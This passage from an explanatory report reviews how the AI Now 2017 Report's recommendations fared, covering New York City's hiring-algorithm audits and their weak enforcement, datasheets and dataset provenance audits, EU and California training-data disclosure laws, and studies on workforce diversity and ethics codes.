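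The published ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the ratios could change if all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group and the tool had selected either none or all of them. In the city's example, which includes 250 unidentified applicants, the ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants could lie anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is deliberately extreme. Under it, 70 percent of the ratios in the real audits could have fallen below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure was 28 percent.

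Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The rules allow "test data" when there is too little historical data, and auditors have sometimes filled the gap with applicant scores from a random-number generator. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, even if little or none of the data comes from the employer's own hiring. These practices show why recommendation 7 was needed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

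The audits also fell short on clear versioning, which is part of recommendation 2. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the old one's web address, erasing the earlier results. Without version numbers, Gerchick and colleagues could not easily tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool changed or only because the applicants did. They recommend that the enforcement agency run a public archive of all audits and that overwriting old audits be banned. Both measures would cost little and make other failings easier to find.

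### Who checks the checkers?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. This works poorly for hiring software because a rejected applicant may never learn that a tool was involved. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the city's hotline had misrouted 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about such tools. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

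Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, or a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year according to Wright and colleagues. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio might help the plaintiffs. An honest employer takes a legal risk that a less scrupulous one avoids by deciding that the law doesn't cover its tool.

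Since 1 January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it. New York City's law, by contrast, makes an employer publish a bad ratio but does not itself stop the employer from using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, returning to the research that recommendation 4 called for.

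The AI Now Institute had turned to regulators well before New York's law took effect. In the first of their 2018 recommendations, Whittaker and colleagues called on governments to give agencies in each sector more power to "oversee, audit, and monitor" AI. They doubted that a national AI safety body or a general certification scheme would have the expertise for this, and pointed to America's aviation and road-safety regulators as better models. Their sector-by-sector approach is hard to reconcile with recommendation 7 if that called for general standards, since a measure that suits bail decisions may be useless in hiring. Whittaker and colleagues still wanted outside experts to audit important systems and publish their findings.

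Some researchers worry that audits can do harm by certifying poor systems as sound, which critics call "audit washing", or that auditors will come to serve the companies they examine. Gerchick and colleagues found some evidence for this concern. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. They proposed stricter audits because they thought the faults lay largely in what the law required.

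New York's experience partly supports the case for expert regulators. The federal agency that polices job discrimination would usually need a complaint before it could see the figures, and the city department that reviews the audits failed to follow its own procedures. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller found that the department had not used its formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether employers had broken the law. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and plans to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

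## What became of the recommendations on datasets, workforce and ethics codes?

An audit can show that a hiring tool selects few Black applicants without showing why. Recommendations 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 of the AI Now 2017 Report deal with possible causes: the data a system learns from, the people who build it, their tendency to treat bias as an engineering fault, and unenforced codes of conduct.

### How skewed data enters a model

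Campolo and colleagues illustrate the data problem with an experiment by OpenAI, which trained a model to "speak" using a year of messages from the discussion forum Reddit. The model learned to write like Reddit's users, who are not typical of people on the internet. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all the examples. If nine in ten examples come from one group, an improvement for that group counts nine times as much as the same improvement for everyone else.

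Developers use such data because building a large dataset from scratch is expensive. They scrape the web or reuse what an app has already collected, and both sources tend to overrepresent people who can afford more devices. Labelling can add a second skew. People label much of the data by hand, using categories they are given. If the only choices for a face are "male" and "female", every face gets one of those labels, and the training data doesn't show where a labeller was unsure.

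Recommendation 5 therefore has two parts: standards for keeping records, and studies of the datasets already in circulation.

### Datasheets

Five months after the AI Now 2017 Report, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern et al., 2018) proposed a standard form for documenting datasets. Crawford, one of the paper's seven authors, is the only documented link between the two works. The paper's 2020 version does not cite the report. Its authors modeled the form on the electronics industry's practice of supplying every component with a sheet of test results and recommended uses.

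A datasheet has seven groups of questions, which cover why the creators made the dataset and who paid for it, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues filled in an example for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs that researchers released in 2007 for work on face recognition. The table paraphrases some of the entries.

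| Question | Answer for Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|
| What is the dataset for? | Judging whether two photographs show the same person |
| How much does it contain? | 13,233 images of 5,749 people |
| Which groups does it contain? | 77.5% male and 22.5% female; 83.5% White, 8.5% Black and 8% Asian |
| How did the creators collect it? | Software gathered photographs from online news articles, and an operator took the names from the captions |
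| Did the people consent? | No |
| Did anyone review the ethics? | Unknown |

The third row is probably the most useful to a developer. On a test with those proportions, a program could score about 95 percent overall while being right only 73 percent of the time for Black people and 97 percent for everyone else.

According to the section on cleaning, the creators used an automatic detector to find faces in the photographs and then removed by hand anything that was not a face. They list no similar step for faces the detector missed. If the detector worked badly for some kinds of people, those people are missing from the dataset, and no test on the dataset would reveal it.

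The demographic figures were not available when the dataset came out in 2007. Other researchers published them seven years later, after crowd workers had judged the age, gender and race of the people in the pictures. An honest creator filling in the form at the time would have had to answer "unknown", so the form alone would not have been enough. Someone had to measure the demographics of the existing dataset, as proposed in the second part of recommendation 5.

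Datasheets also do less than the first part asks. Gebru and colleagues state that they did not design them to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. A datasheet is the creator's own account of one dataset, and its value depends on the creator's candour. When the researchers tested draft questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form.

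Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets by 2020. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still treats datasheets as the standard and proposes adding questions on security. However, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) observed that the scale of modern data collection and the fear of copyright claims had led to fewer datasheets.

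### An audit of 1,858 datasets

Mahari and colleagues examined 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets. Developers use these collections to fine-tune language models, which means training them further so that they follow instructions or behave better. The auditors looked for each dataset's creators, the original source of its text and its licence. Because the collections rarely listed the sources, volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers to find them.

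Developers often get datasets from GitHub, Hugging Face or Papers with Code. These sites gave no licence for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets, and the auditors cut that share to 30 percent. The sites also described licences as more permissive than they were in 16 to 29 percent of cases, often because a contributor had taken the accompanying code's licence to cover the data. Of the 352 datasets the auditors classed as non-commercial, Hugging Face listed 113 as open to commercial use. That count depends partly on a disputed decision to treat OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence.

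Mahari and colleagues report in their audit that 66 percent of the licences on Hugging Face were in the wrong category, but by their own counts about three-quarters of these mismatches were blanks that the auditors could fill in, rather than incorrect labels. A cautious developer will avoid a dataset with a blank licence but may unknowingly break the terms of one with a wrong licence.

Missing licences and bias are different problems, but they can have the same cause. When people repeatedly combine and rename datasets, the record of where the text came from gets lost. Someone who can't find out who owns a text is also unlikely to know which people it leaves out. The auditors checked for one kind of omission and found that the datasets had little or no coverage of the languages of Asia, Africa and South America.

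Mahari and colleagues responded with software that writes a "provenance card" automatically and can merge the cards when someone merges the datasets. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automation because they wanted creators to think about their choices while writing. But a developer using the Flan Collection, which contains 450 datasets, can't realistically read a manually written datasheet for each one. Software can copy only what someone has recorded, though, so automatic cards would work best if the creators had written datasheets too.

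### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

Two governments have since made some disclosure about training data compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this summary as a "common minimal baseline". A company must describe its public and private datasets, the material it scraped from websites, the data it collected from users, and any synthetic data.

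The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Act gave the EU's AI Office no power to enforce it until 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, though many of those companies had released updated models since the form appeared. The search took place before companies faced penalties, so it doesn't show how they behaved afterwards, but it suggests they would have published little voluntarily.

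California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued a few days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported xAI's argument that its datasets were trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company relies on the First Amendment, which limits the state's power to compel speech, and on the Fifth and Fourteenth, which protect property and due process.

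On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not rule that the law was constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, filed a brief in July calling for greater transparency, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a ruling later in 2026 and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, in its guide *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). Lawfare expects the ruling to help settle how strictly courts review other transparency laws.

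CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's writing and personal data as its own secret. That is a fair complaint about the data, but a company's choice of sources can be secret even if every source is public. The better answer to xAI is that a high-level summary reveals the sources without revealing how much data came from each. But someone looking for a skew like Reddit's needs those amounts, so a summary that reveals less to competitors is also likely to be less useful for finding bias.

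Both laws resemble recommendation 5, but the EU law's summaries are meant chiefly to help people enforce copyright, data-protection and other rights. An author might learn from a summary that a company had scraped a certain website, but not which groups of people the model works badly for.

### Does a narrow workforce build biased systems?

Campolo and colleagues also trace bias to the people who build AI. They cite American figures in which women made up about 18 percent of computer science graduates and 11 percent of computer engineers. African Americans and Hispanics made up 11 percent of technology workers but 27 percent of the population. These figures describe computing in general, and in recommendation 8 they ask for more detailed ones on AI itself.

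The numbers show that the workforce was unrepresentative. Whether this was unfair depends on how it came about. Women did much of the early programming, when employers regarded it as secretarial work, and often received low pay and little credit. Margaret Masterman founded a leading language-research unit in Cambridge, yet male colleagues and students got the credit for pioneering work in the field. If people still face such treatment, they have grounds for complaint whether or not it affects the software.

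Campolo and colleagues also claim that an unrepresentative workforce builds more biased systems. They treat this as close to certain, writing that developers' life experiences will "necessarily be reflected in the AI they create". In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested the idea experimentally.

The researchers recruited about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them from a university bootcamp and the rest from a freelancing website, and assigned them at random to four groups. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information on a job application, and applied it to 20,000 new people.

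| Group | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrepresentative sample | None |
| 2 | Representative sample | None |
| 3 | Unrepresentative sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Unrepresentative sample | The reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting for such samples |

Unlike an employer, these researchers had outcomes for everyone, in the form of test scores. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants who differed only in gender, to see whether the predictions changed.

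Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with the representative sample produced less biased predictions, and a third of the benefit arose because good data led them to work longer and respond more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed less implicit gender bias on a psychological test.

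The result for women is more informative than the result for Black and Latino engineers. Women made up 29 percent of the engineers, but only about 5 percent were Black or Latino, some 20 people spread over four groups, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference for them. The researchers also chose the task and supplied the data, whereas developers at a company may influence what a system predicts, whose data it uses and whether the company builds it at all. A more diverse staff could greatly affect those choices even if it didn't write better code for a set assignment.

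Cowgill and colleagues did find one advantage of mixed teams. Engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so averaging two men's predictions removed less error than averaging a man's and a woman's. If two sets of errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore removes 10 percent of the variance when the correlation is 0.8 and 40 percent when it is 0.2. A mixed team that combined its members' work could make better predictions even if none of them were less biased.

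The experiment weakens the claim that hiring more women or minorities will by itself remove bias from code, but not the case for recommendation 8, because an employer who treats people unfairly should have to disclose its workforce figures whether or not diversity reduces bias in code. The experiment suggests that a company worried about biased predictions should put any extra money into better data first.

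Recommendation 9, on hiring experts from outside engineering and giving them power over decisions, is harder to check. Counting the sociologists a company employs would not show whether they influence its decisions. Better evidence would be who can delay a product and how often they have done so. Experts from outside engineering also won't always push for more openness. When lawyers reviewed the draft datasheet, the researchers replaced questions that asked directly about regulatory compliance with factual questions.

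### What a technical fix leaves out

Even a perfectly representative sample can record past discrimination, as with the lender whose accurate model shut out people in precarious positions. Campolo and colleagues also describe American school records that show racial disparities in punishment and in recommendations for advanced courses. To see which of those decisions were unfair, a company using the records would need people who know how schools work.

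Recommendation 6 makes this point more generally. The AI Now 2017 Report says that bias has a long history in each field, and that engineers who look for a one-time "fix" may oversimplify it. It cites decades of research showing that foot patrols and good relations with residents reduce bias in policing. An engineer correcting a program that predicts where crime will happen would probably not think of foot patrols, because the program's output is a list of places.

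An engineer could reply that reforming schools or police forces takes decades, and that making a model less unfair this year helps real people. The Columbia experiment partly supports this reply. Engineers who understood the guide to correcting their samples did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. The reminder improved accuracy mainly by making predictions less erratic and did little to reduce bias.

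So the technique worked, but few people used it properly. That is a problem of training, incentives and management, which engineers can't solve with a better formula. In Recommendation 6, AI Now calls for research to go "beyond" technical methods, not to abandon them, so it could accept the engineer's reply. It would object only if a company corrected its sample and then declared the problem solved.

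### Do ethics codes change decisions?

Recommendation 10 is based on the assumption that ethical codes do little without oversight. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, affects how people make ethical decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

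Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. For each dilemma, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals. The result did not change when they left out students who had barely looked at the code.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the code changed roughly a quarter of the answers on a dilemma. On the dilemma about a duty to report a problem, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the same action, compared with 59 percent of the others, and the gap among students was similar. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but if the effect were real, it would be worth having.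 Studies of codes in other professions have had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a general statement. Participants only said what they would do, and their answers put no job or promotion at risk.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced their emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the 105 professionals, 42 were willing to write such software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the real scandal afterwards would write it, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories may influence developers more than principles do. They may be right, although students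 who follow the news could differ from their classmates in other ways.

Some engineers at Volkswagen saw the problem and raised it with their managers, but they did not go to the authorities, and the cars went on sale. Researchers estimate that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States. By 2017, the scandal had cost the company $30 billion. A better-written ethics code would probably not have helped engineers who already knew that the software was wrong. They needed someone outside the chain of command who could act on their objection, and some assurance that raising it would not end their careers. Recommendation 10 is a step towards this, because under it ethical principles would affect promotions and product releases.
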